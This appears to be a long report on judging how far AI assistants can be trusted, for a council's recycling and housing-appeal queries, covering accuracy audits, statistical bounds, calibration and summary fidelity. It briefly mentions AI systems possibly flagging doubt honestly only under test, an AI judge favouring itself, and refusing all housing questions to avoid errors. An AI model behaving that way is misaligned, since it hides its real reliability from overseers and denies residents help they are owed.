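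So a person can deserve trust without being reliable at the task in question. Dorsch and Deroy think AI cannot deserve trust in this way, because it has no good character to make up for a missing record of reliability. They also argue that giving AI a good character would do little for users. Their example is a tool that scores reports of child mistreatment for a welfare service. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides, using the score as one piece of information. The screener needs to know whether the score is right about the child in the report. If the tool had emotions and reported that it gave a score of 15 out of 20 because of fear, she would still have to find out what there was to be afraid of.

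They conclude that developers should make such systems reliable and tell users how reliable they are, and that moral trust is unnecessary. They cite findings that people rely on a system more appropriately when they see a reliability score. One such score is F1, which combines the proportion of the system's identified cases that are real with the proportion of all real cases that it identifies.

Dorsch and Deroy limit this argument to systems trained on data with a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to compare the output with. A question about recycling days has a correct answer, but it is much less clear what the correct answer is when the task is to decide which parts of a father's letter matter most. A general score is also of limited use to the screener, because she can learn from it how often the tool is right but not whether it is right about the call she has just taken.

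They think a reliable system needs something like metacognition, the ability to judge the quality of its own information and act accordingly. That ability could help here by letting the system signal doubt about a particular answer.

### Contracts and monitoring

A supplier might also earn trust for a modest system by promising little and keeping those promises. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) summarises the "contractual trust" approach of Jacovi and colleagues as the view that an AI deserves trust exactly when it does its intended job in the setting where people use it. The "contracts" are functions the system is supposed to maintain, which its designers turn into technical requirements. The approach derives from Hawley's commitment account of trust.

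This means a system that is often wrong can deserve trust, as long as the contract covers only what it does well. An assistant that is unreliable on housing law could have a contract that covers only recycling days. The system must still keep its contract reliably. A contract can also be too weak. If it permits one wrong appeal deadline in five, the assistant can keep it perfectly while tenants lose their homes. Someone therefore has to decide how many errors the contract should allow.

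Ferrario's account, which treats trust as a measurable property of reliance, offers a way to approach that decision. In his view, people trust a system more when they monitor it less and are more confident that it will succeed. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but Bob also studies its documentation, interrupts other doctors to ask for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface. Their decisions are equally good, but Bob trusts the system less and spends a great deal of time checking it.

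On this account, an official who is too busy to open any letters trusts the summaries a good deal, even if she thinks they are poor. Some philosophers will find this notion of trust too undemanding. Ferrario deals with such cases by also requiring calibration, meaning that people's reliance should result from what the system can actually do. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative version of the account systematically. The account appeals to an assessor because it replaces the question of how reliable the system must be with the question of when it makes sense to stop checking, which can be answered by arithmetic.

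### Two thresholds

Suppose that acting on a correct answer brings a gain of b, and acting on a wrong one brings a loss of c. Leaving the system alone brings neither. If the system is right with probability p, someone who acts on its answers without checking gains pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is better than nothing when

p > c / (b + c).

Now suppose that she can check any answer perfectly, at a cost of k, and discard it if it is wrong. She keeps the gain from correct answers, avoids the losses, and pays for every check, so her average gain is pb − k. Compared with acting unchecked, checking costs k and saves (1 − p)c. Dropping the check therefore pays only when (1 − p)c < k, which is the same as

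p > 1 − k/c.

With invented values of b = 1, c = 9 and k = 0.1, a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and checking takes little effort. The first threshold is then 90% and the second about 98.9%.

| Answers that are right | Average gain, unchecked | Average gain, all checked | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.50 | −0.05 | Leave it alone |
| 80% | −1.00 | 0.70 | Use it and check |
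| 95% | 0.50 | 0.85 | Use it and check |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.89 | Use it unchecked |

If trust only means relying on a system, it can require less reliability than people might expect. With these values, a system that is right a little more than 10% of the time is worth using for someone who checks everything. If trust means no longer checking, the same person needs the system to be right 98.9% of the time. The gap between these figures depends on how much a check costs. If it costs more than 0.9, checking is never worthwhile, and the system is worth relying on only if it is right more than 90% of the time.

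Both thresholds depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. Suppose the effort of a check still counts as 0.1, where the benefit of a correct answer is 1. If a wrong recycling day does as much harm as a correct one does good, relying on the assistant unchecked is better than ignoring it when its accuracy is above 50%, and better than checking its answers when its accuracy is above 90%. If a wrong appeal deadline does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, those thresholds rise to 99% and about 99.9%. An assistant that is equally accurate on both could therefore be reliable enough for recycling days but not for appeal deadlines.

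The arithmetic treats checks as perfect, and few are. It also relies on averages, which are a poor guide for someone who could not recover from a single large loss, such as a tenant who might lose their only home. And it counts a check only as a way to catch an error, whereas Ferrario points out that monitoring can also give people grounds to monitor less later. Someone who stops checking will not notice if p falls, so it is worth checking a sample of answers even above the second threshold.

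Pritchard would object that the formulas contain only probabilities and leave out how easily an answer could have been wrong. We can partly answer this objection by defining p as the probability of a correct answer under the conditions the user will face. If a slight change of wording halves the accuracy, 99% is too high a value for p.

### An unreliable system with reliable answers

So far p has been the same for every answer. Suppose instead that a system is right 80% of the time overall but flags 30% of its answers as doubtful, and that 99% of the others are right. In 1,000 answers there are 700 without a flag, of which 693 are right and 7 wrong. The 300 flagged answers include 107 that are right and 193 that are wrong. (These figures, like the values above, are invented.)

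Overall, this system fails even the 90% threshold, but its unflagged answers pass the stricter threshold of 98.9%. A user can reasonably act on those without checking them, and check or ignore the flagged ones. If trust means no longer checking, she can trust the unflagged answers even though the system as a whole is unreliable.

The value of the flags depends on whether the user can check the answers. An official who checks all 1,000 answers gains 700, while checking only the flagged ones gains her 707. She makes 700 fewer checks but gains only 7 more, because the unflagged answers are 99% accurate, which is very close to the threshold above which checking is not worthwhile. A resident who cannot check would lose 1,000 by acting on every answer, but would gain 630 by acting only on the unflagged ones.

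A second system might be right 95% of the time but flag nothing. The official should prefer it, because she gains 850 by checking all its answers. The resident would gain only 500 from it and is better off with the system that is right 80% of the time. An assessor who compared the two systems on overall accuracy alone would choose the wrong one for the resident.

Flags could also address Pritchard's point that users cannot tell which answers are fragile. If a system flagged every answer that could easily have been wrong, the unflagged answers would be safe in his sense. The 99% in the example doesn't establish this, since 7 wrong answers still have no flag. Whether the unflagged answers are safe would depend on whether those 7 errors come from a few odd cases or could have turned up anywhere.

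All of this assumes that the system honestly flags its doubtful answers in ordinary use as it did under test, and that the flags stay accurate as questions and rules change. Measurement can establish how well flags match errors at one time, but whether anyone can verify honest behaviour is a harder problem. Even a fall in accuracy on the unflagged answers from 99% to 98% would mean that the official should go back to checking them. A supplier might also reduce the number of flags because customers find them annoying. If a system that gets 800 of 1,000 answers right flagged only 100, then even if every flagged answer were wrong, only 800 of the other 900 would be right. That is about 89%, too low for the resident to act on any of them unchecked.

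## Measuring how often the system is right

The thresholds worked out for the council depend on p, the probability that an answer is right, and every value of p so far was invented. To estimate p, an assessor puts questions to the system, compares the replies with answers known to be correct, and counts how many are right. Auditors who did this in the first half of 2026 reported faults in from under 10% to 90% of chatbots' answers, although they tested many of the same companies' products. Most of that spread comes from differences in the questions they asked and in what they counted as a fault. The assessor has to choose the questions and define a fault before looking at any replies.

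### Choosing the questions and fixing the marks

The questions should come from users. A council can take them from its phone log and from searches on its website. Staff who make up questions tend to use the council's own vocabulary, so they write "How do I report a change of circumstances?" where a resident would write "my daughter's moved out, do I have to tell you". AI-written questions also tend to sound unnatural, because they are stiff and full of keywords. When Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used an AI to generate questions about British government services for *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, they therefore modelled them on real posts in online forums, mainly Reddit.

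Next, someone who knows the rules writes a reference answer to each question, with the page that supports it and the date from which it applies. They do this before reading the system's replies, because reading a fluent reply first can make a marker too lenient.

The assessor also needs a rule for replies that are partly right. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) provides one. For this experiment, the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access.

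NPR then checked whether each reply opened with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that met all three criteria was a "debunk", one that met none was a complete failure, and any other was "muddled", which NPR also counted as failing. On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

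The muddled category matters because a muddled reply can mislead someone who reads only the beginning. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected to NPR's method, arguing that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links. That is a fair point for patient readers, but a resident who reads only two lines would miss a caveat in the sixth paragraph. An assessor could reasonably mark such replies either way, as long as the choice is made before anyone knows which product it favours.

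Accuracy, sourcing, currency, consistency and expressed uncertainty need separate scores, because a system can do well on one and badly on another, and the remedies differ. For example, a true statement may link to a page that does not support it. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources failed to support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Few of those claims were fabricated, but a reader who followed the link to check one would not find support for it there.

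A combined score can hide differences in accuracy. *Can AI answer your money questions?*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, gave each reply up to 20 marks for accuracy and up to 20 for each of four other qualities, including clarity, so a well-organised reply could make up for marks lost on wrong facts. The five free tools scored between 58% and 67% for accuracy over 15 questions, but these are percentages of the available marks, not of answers that were right.

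### The same 22 questions for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has gone further than most auditors in repeating its questions. From mid-July 2026 its team asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. As Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* explains, fact-checkers annotated the replies by hand and scored them on five criteria:

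- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence;
- transparency, which covers sources, uncertainty and the line between fact and opinion;
- timeliness, meaning whether the information is current and whether the chatbot recognises when it may not be;
- consistency over time and between different wordings;
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

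The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. In its coverage of the report, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber describes the answers as generally correct. The errors are still instructive because a less careful test would have missed several of them.

One question asked how many migrants had reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. On 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had taken the total reported up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals recorded in July:

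14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210.

The subtraction is correct, but the first figure included arrivals on 1 August, so the result covers January to June plus one day in August. The right figure is 12,210 minus that day's arrivals. A marker who checked the two inputs and the subtraction would have found nothing wrong. Exposing the mistake required a reference answer for January to June. Gemini could have avoided the mistake by quoting the official figure instead of calculating its own.

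Other errors appeared only on some days. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A single test can easily miss a fault like this. If a hypothetical chatbot were right on 60 days out of 70, an assessor who asked once on a random day would have an 86% chance of seeing the right answer.

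The chatbots also gave outdated information. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025, more than a year earlier. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham took over. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere in it. A council faces the same risk on a smaller scale, because its neighbours' websites contain parking rules that look just like its own.

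Full Fact's repeated testing is good for finding what kinds of errors chatbots make. But it used 22 questions selected by fact-checkers, so it cannot establish how often chatbots are wrong about the questions people in Britain ask.

The charity also asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online. Full Fact (2026) reports that multiple chatbots gave misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about the claims. It is worrying that the errors continued, but we can't calculate an error rate from a collection of errors without knowing the total number of answers. Forty errors would be a rate of 10% in 400 answers, but 0.1% in 40,000.

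### Why published error rates disagree

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a test of how well chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*, the test used 30 core questions, such as "How did the recent LA fires start?", and the journalists did not know which chatbot had written each answer.

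Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* takes its headline from the 45% of answers that had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The chatbots were therefore wrong either nearly half the time or one time in five, depending on whether an answer with a bad citation counts as wrong. The EBU and BBC concluded that AI assistants are still not a reliable way to get the news, which seems fair on either figure.

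The gap is wider in a test by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots. Its *Introducing NewsBench* warns of a 90% chance that a chatbot's reply about the American midterm elections will be flawed. A flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. It also reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts, though the startup calls the answers "expert-judged". Before relying on either percentage, an assessor would want to know how often human experts agree with the model's grades.

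A system's score also depends on the question format. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting in six regional services. The best systems got over 90% right when they could pick from a list of options, but their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to write the answer. Residents' questions don't come with a list of options, so an assessor should be wary of a supplier's multiple-choice score.

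Easy questions produce low error rates. ASIS International notes that in the EBU and BBC study, straightforward factual questions, such as where Elon Musk was born, were less likely to produce answers with significant problems. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) instead tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims that were already spreading, and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Google called the questions in the NPR test "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Google is probably right, but a test of how a system handles deliberate falsehoods has to use unusual questions, and averaging its result with that of a test of ordinary questions would be a mistake.

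Date and product tier explain much of the rest. In April 2026 the press reported that about half of free chatbots' health answers were faulty. Business Day's *Medical journal sounds warning about reliability of health information from AI chatbots* (2026) identifies the source as a study in *BMJ Open* led by Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute. The researchers tested the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok in February 2025, 14 months before the headlines. Two experts in each field rated 20% of the answers "highly problematic" and another 30% "somewhat problematic". A problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead someone who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. That is a sensible standard for health advice, but an answer can be problematic without being false.

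Bruce Bassett, a professor of AI, told the newspaper that the findings might already be out of date, since companies update chatbots every few months. Emile Stipp, who runs an AI business, said that commercially deployed models are much more accurate than the free ones. He has an interest in that being true, but a buyer can test the claim. Testing free versions was the right way to learn what the public gets, but the council needs to test the product it would pay for, with the settings it would use.

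An assessor also needs something to compare an error rate with. NPR checked the first page of ordinary search results for the same questions, and counted a failure when the only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often, though the comparison with the summaries is rough because Bing produced one for under half the questions. The council's natural comparison is its own phone line. An assessor could have someone call the clerks with the same questions and mark their answers by the same rules.

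After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced an AI summary. This protects users from those particular errors, but nobody can now use the same queries to test whether the system has improved in general. An assessor should therefore keep some questions secret from the supplier, as Majithia and colleagues did with part of their collection.

### A test built for public services

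That collection, CitizenQuery-UK, is the closest published match to what the council needs. It contains 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers, generated from 2,781 pages of the British government's website, gov.uk. The questions are written as if asked by people of different ages, incomes and levels of digital skill. The researchers tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and four on a sample of 500.

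To score a long reply, a program first splits it into single claims and checks each one against the facts in the reference answer. Precision, P, is the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, with a ceiling of 1. The score combines them:

score = 2PR / (P + R).

A reply loses precision if it makes many unsupported claims and recall if it makes too few supported ones. Without examples of good answers to copy, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87.

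Those averages include a long tail of bad answers. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.956, so half its answers did at least that well, but its mean was only 0.810. The mean would be almost the same if 85% of its answers scored 0.956 and the other 15% scored zero. The real scores surely vary more than that, but a minority of very poor answers must be pulling the mean down. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median, 0.923, but a higher mean, 0.873, because its scores varied less. A council might well prefer Haiku's pattern, since excellent answers to other people don't help a tenant who gets a terrible one. The comparison is only approximate because the two models answered different numbers of questions.

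Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives examples of unusually bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, generated the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. GPT-OSS-20B's answer restricted Guardian's Allowance to guardians of a child who has died, when the benefit is for people raising a child whose parents have died.

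The scoring formula can give a high score to a reply that gets a deadline wrong or leaves it out. Suppose a reference answer contains five facts, one of which is that a tenant has 21 days to appeal. A reply could cover the other four facts in eight supported claims and add that she has 28 days. Its precision would be 8/9, and its recall would be 1 because eight supported claims are more than enough to match five facts. It would score 0.94, higher than the median of nine of the 11 models, but the tenant would miss her appeal. If the reply left out the deadline, it would score 1. An assessor who uses a score like this should also mark each critical fact as right, wrong or missing.

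The judge's scores may be unreliable too. Llama 3.1 8B marked every reply, including its own, and scored higher on average than ChatGPT 5.2. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured itself. It may also have been lenient in general. Claude 4.5 Haiku's replies contained on average about 17 more claims than the reference answers, which were typically only 500 characters long. Its mean score is possible only if the judge accepted at least 77% of its claims on average, and it is hard to see how such short reference answers could support so many. The researchers compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgements and found close agreement, but an assessor using an AI judge should still read a few dozen of its verdicts, particularly the favourable ones.

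Showing the models three sample answers usually made them write less, and in five of the six cases where they wrote less, their scores fell. Asking the assistant to be brief might therefore make it less accurate, so the council should choose the answer style before testing.

CitizenQuery-UK mostly measures what models have retained from training, whereas the assistant would be able to consult the council's web pages, which will probably help. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a Stanford test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, which supports the general idea of giving models selected evidence. But an assistant that consults pages can pick the wrong one or an old one, so the assessor should record which page it used so that staff know whether to correct the page or the assistant.

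### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that the assistant answers 300 test questions without a single error. It would be wrong to conclude that it makes none. If its true error rate is e and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

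(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound. For 300 answers without an error, it is 3/300, or 1%. A system that was wrong 1% of the time would pass such a test slightly less than once in 20 attempts, so the council could claim an error rate below 1%, but not below any smaller figure. Thirty answers without an error, the number each chatbot in the NPR test could have given, would support only a claim of "below 10%".

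Even a few errors raise the bound considerably:

| Errors found | Upper bound after 300 tests | Upper bound after 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

The condition people most often forget is that the answers must be independent. Full Fact's schedule would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, by asking 22 questions a day for 70 days. If one chatbot had answered them all correctly, 3/n would give an upper bound on its error rate of just under 0.2%. But a chatbot that gets the voter ID rules right on Monday will probably get them right on Tuesday, so the second answer adds little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of times each question was asked and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 70 and an invented correlation of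 0.5, the 1,540 answers are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 7%.

The correction still assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask and that the system stays the same after the test. A sample of ordinary questions also cannot rule out misbehaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

A system that is sometimes wrong is much easier to use if it signals when. Calibration is the match between the confidence a system expresses and how often it is right. To measure it, an assessor groups the answers by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. Here is an invented result for 1,000 answers:

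| Stated confidence | Answers | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 50% | 10 points |

A common summary is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points, and the system is overconfident in every group.

The assessor should also check how far accuracy falls between the most and least confident groups, because a small gap is not enough by itself. In the table, accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. This system is right 78.5% of the time overall, so if it attached "78.5% sure" to every answer, its average gap would be zero. But the label would be useless as a warning, because good and bad answers would carry the same one.

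Most chatbots express confidence in words, if at all. An assessor can ask markers who don't know which answers were right to sort phrases such as "probably" and "you may want to check" into a few levels of confidence. The assessor can also make the system give a percentage, but that number could be wrong too and needs testing like any other output.

The 2026 evidence on calibration is mostly indirect and not encouraging. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that chatbots sound equally confident whether an answer is correct, outdated or about something that has not happened yet. Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If human marking confirms this, polish is a warning sign, and users are wrong to trust an answer more because of it.

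Abstention, or declining to answer, is the simplest way for a system to express doubt. In CitizenQuery-UK, no model abstained on more than 1.6% of questions, and ChatGPT 5.2 abstained on 0.2% or less. Most of these rates are too low to distinguish from detection errors, because the program that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers. The definition of abstention was also broad, since it included replies that only rejected the premise of a question.

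Companies have some reason to discourage chatbots from declining to answer, because one that admits ignorance looks worse than a rival that answers. NewsGuard found in its 2025 audit that chatbots no longer declined any questions about false claims in the news, and that 35% of their answers were wrong.

Scoring can encourage the same behaviour. Declining a question can protect the user from a wrong answer, but it earns no credit in a count of correct answers, just as flags earned none under overall accuracy in the earlier comparison of two systems. The assessor should report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately, and check which questions the system declined. If an assistant avoids errors by refusing every housing question, tenants have to go back to a phone line that opens only on weekdays.

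### Testing the council's assistant

The council's assessor might draw 300 questions about recycling and 300 about housing appeals from last year's phone log. (All figures here are invented.) Questions about appeals are rare, but wrong answers to them do the most harm. A random sample of 600 calls might include only a dozen, too few to judge how well the system answers them. To estimate the overall error rate, the assessor can weight the results by how often residents ask about each subject.

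A housing officer writes the reference answers and marks each deadline as critical. The assessor adds some leading versions of the questions, such as "I've got 28 days to appeal, haven't I?" when the limit is 21. If residents will write in other languages, the test has to include them. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, so results in English may not hold in other languages.

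The assessor then asks the assistant a small set of questions every day for ten weeks, including the week in which parking charges change. Two people separately mark a share of the answers, and if they often disagree, the scoring rules need rewriting before anyone draws conclusions. The assessor uses the daily answers to measure how consistent and up to date the assistant is, and does not count them in the sample size, n.

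Suppose that the assistant makes 6 errors on recycling and none on appeals. The upper bound on its error rate is then about 4% for recycling and 1% for appeals. Although it did better on appeals, residents could reasonably use it unchecked only for recycling, because the threshold there was 90% accuracy. For appeal deadlines the threshold was about 99.9%, and showing that would take 3,000 independent questions without an error. The council probably has no more than a few dozen different deadlines, and rewordings of the same questions would not be independent, so more testing of this kind cannot show that the assistant meets the threshold. The council could instead have the assistant show the deadline from a list that the housing officer maintains, next to a link to the rule, so that a tenant can check the deadline.

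## Testing whether messages between people arrive unchanged

When an assistant summarises a father's letter to the council about his flat, the summary has to match what he meant, and only he can confirm that it does. Council staff therefore can't write the reference answer, as a housing officer could for a question about appeal deadlines, where the rule doesn't depend on what the person asking has in mind. Suppose the father writes that an official promised him a ground-floor flat in March, and he has misremembered. An assistant that quietly corrected him would do well on a test of facts, but the official reading the letter needs to know what he believes the council promised.

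The letter is a good guide to what he meant, but it doesn't show which parts matter most. He may have mentioned his son's wheelchair, a damp wall and a rude phone call in the order they came to mind, and a one-paragraph summary may not have room for all three. Even a carefully worded summary can give an official the wrong idea. So an assessor testing fidelity has to ask the sender what mattered and the recipient what she understood.

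### A system designed to carry meaning

*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* describes a system built for this purpose, called LAAC (short for "LLM as a Communicator"). Its developers, three researchers at Iowa State University, wanted to end a wasteful routine in which senders use AI to inflate a few points into pages, and recipients use AI to shrink the pages back into points. LAAC divides the work among three agents, which are language models with different instructions:

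1. The interviewing agent questions the sender. It should ask for clarification instead of guessing.
2. The extracting agent turns the interview into a structured record, which the sender can review and correct.
3. The answering agent replies to recipients' questions using only that record. It should admit when the record has no answer.

The developers built a version for academic papers, in which reviewers question the record instead of reading a manuscript. They measured how well the system captured the sender's information, whether it produced the same record each time, and whether its answers stuck to the record.

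| Measure | What the test compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture fidelity | The record with the original paper | 85–90% for abstracts and main contributions, 60–70% for detailed methods and statistics |
| Reproducibility | Ten records made from one interview | A limitation stated in the interview appeared in 7 of them |
| Response integrity | Answers with the record | 82% of answerable questions answered accurately, 31% of unanswerable ones answered with an invention |

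An author's statement that a method reached 94.3% accuracy could become "high accuracy was achieved", which is true but doesn't help a reviewer compare two methods. The record sometimes mixed up earlier work that an author built on with work the author argued against. The answering agent added page numbers and publication years that nobody had supplied, and it rarely expressed uncertainty.

The developers acknowledge that these results are preliminary. The tests used only five computer science papers and 50 questions, and one company's model played all three roles. Seven appearances in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 93%. The developers also varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, between those runs. A deployed system would keep the temperature fixed and might be more consistent. If the 50 questions were split evenly between answerable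 questions, unanswerable questions and questions requiring inference, the 31% would represent only about five inventions.

A more basic limitation is that no real sender took part in the fidelity test. An expert played the author, using the published paper as a script, and the same paper was the standard for judging fidelity. This shows how much of a document is preserved, but a published paper is already explicit and well organised. A resident's letter is shorter, so there is less to lose, but more of its meaning may be implied.

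### How losses multiply

Each stage of LAAC works on what the previous stage passed on, so the losses accumulate. Take the middle of the range for methods and statistics, 65%, and suppose that the answering agent gets 82% of questions about the surviving details right. The share of details that reach the recipient correctly is then

0.65 × 0.82 ≈ 0.53.

This calculation treats errors at the two stages as independent. The true share would be lower if the answering agent also had particular trouble with figures, and higher if the details extracted correctly tend to be easy ones. It also leaves out any corrections the sender makes to the record.

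The other 47% do not all fail in the same way. Imagine a reviewer who asks about 100 such details, and suppose that every detail lost in extraction is simply missing from the record:

| What happens to the detail | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It survives, and the answer is right | 53 |
| It survives, but the answer is inaccurate or incomplete | 12 |
| It is missing, and the agent invents an answer | 11 |
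| It is missing, and the agent admits it | 24 |

The reviewer gets 76 answers. About 70% of them are right, but nothing shows which ones. If extraction distorted some details instead of dropping them, the agent would probably repeat the distortions, and she would get more wrong answers and fewer admissions that the agent doesn't know.

Small losses can add up across steps that each work well. If a council translated a letter, summarised the translation and then let an official ask questions about the summary, and each step preserved 95% of what mattered, only about 86% would reach the official. An assessor who tested each step separately might still approve all three. The test therefore has to cover the whole route from sender to recipient, with separate tests of each step to locate faults.

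### Summaries that claim more than the original

Summaries of research are easier to test than letters, because the limits of each claim are written in the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They checked whether the summaries broadened claims by dropping a quantity (so that a finding about some patients became one about patients in general), changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

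Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries did. When the researchers asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. They also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

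Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims, some of which may well be true. They were right not to, because they were testing fidelity. Even a small change, such as one of tense, can alter the message. If researchers report only that a drug helped the patients in their trial, a summary saying that it helps patients in general has changed their message, even if later trials prove it correct.

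The newest model in the study dates from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current products. But the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, so an assessor should not assume that a later version is more faithful. The output of Anthropic's models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, which shows that the fault isn't inevitable. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%. A council that buys access to a model can often choose this setting, but it should check what else changes, because LAAC's developers found that low temperatures sometimes lost nuance.

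The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes an Apple feature that summarised news notifications on iPhones and displayed the summaries as if they came from the news organisation's own app. One alert under the BBC's name contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. The BBC complained in December 2024. In January, Apple first promised to make the AI's role clearer, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

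The BBC was able to complain because it could compare what its readers had received with what it had published. The father can't make that comparison because he never sees the summary of his letter.

### When a letter makes several points

The published test closest to the council's task used public comments on a proposed American rule about what food shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to decide whether the writer of each of 1,260 comments supported or opposed the rule, and to name the main argument in a word or two.

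On a sample of 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models identified support or opposition correctly 93–96% of the time. But even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models gave the same main argument for only 1.4% of comments. A fixed list of 17 categories, written by nutrition experts, raised full agreement to 30%. The models' choices from that list matched the human labels 41–70% of the time.

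Mistral's model had the highest average score for identifying support and opposition when it could name arguments freely, but the lowest for identifying arguments when it had to use the experts' list. A buyer who tested only whether summaries reported the right side could have chosen the model that was worst at reporting the reasons. The council could make the same mistake if it checks only whether each summary correctly reports an objection to a housing decision, and not whether it gives the reasons for the objection.

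Najera and colleagues argue that many comments support several reasonable readings, so no single way of organising them is correct. For example, a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin wrote about hunger, poor transport and small local shops. The models described the letter in terms of access or nutrition, while a human reader chose food insecurity because it seemed slightly broader, but nobody asked the trainee what they had meant.

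The argument is convincing when an agency has to sort a thousand comments and cannot ask the writers what they meant. It is weaker for a council, which can ask the father whether his letter was mainly about the stairs or the damp. He may accept several summaries as fair, but he can also reject one that a stranger would find reasonable. Staff can still use disagreement between models to decide which letters to read in full.

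Some councils will want one summary of many letters, which adds the risk that the summary underrepresents rare views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions collected from the American public. In two case studies with 1,000 opinions each, people who thought their view was unusual were represented less well than others. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for an open-ended question about AI. Random groups of the same size as a minority showed almost no gap, so group size does not explain the result.

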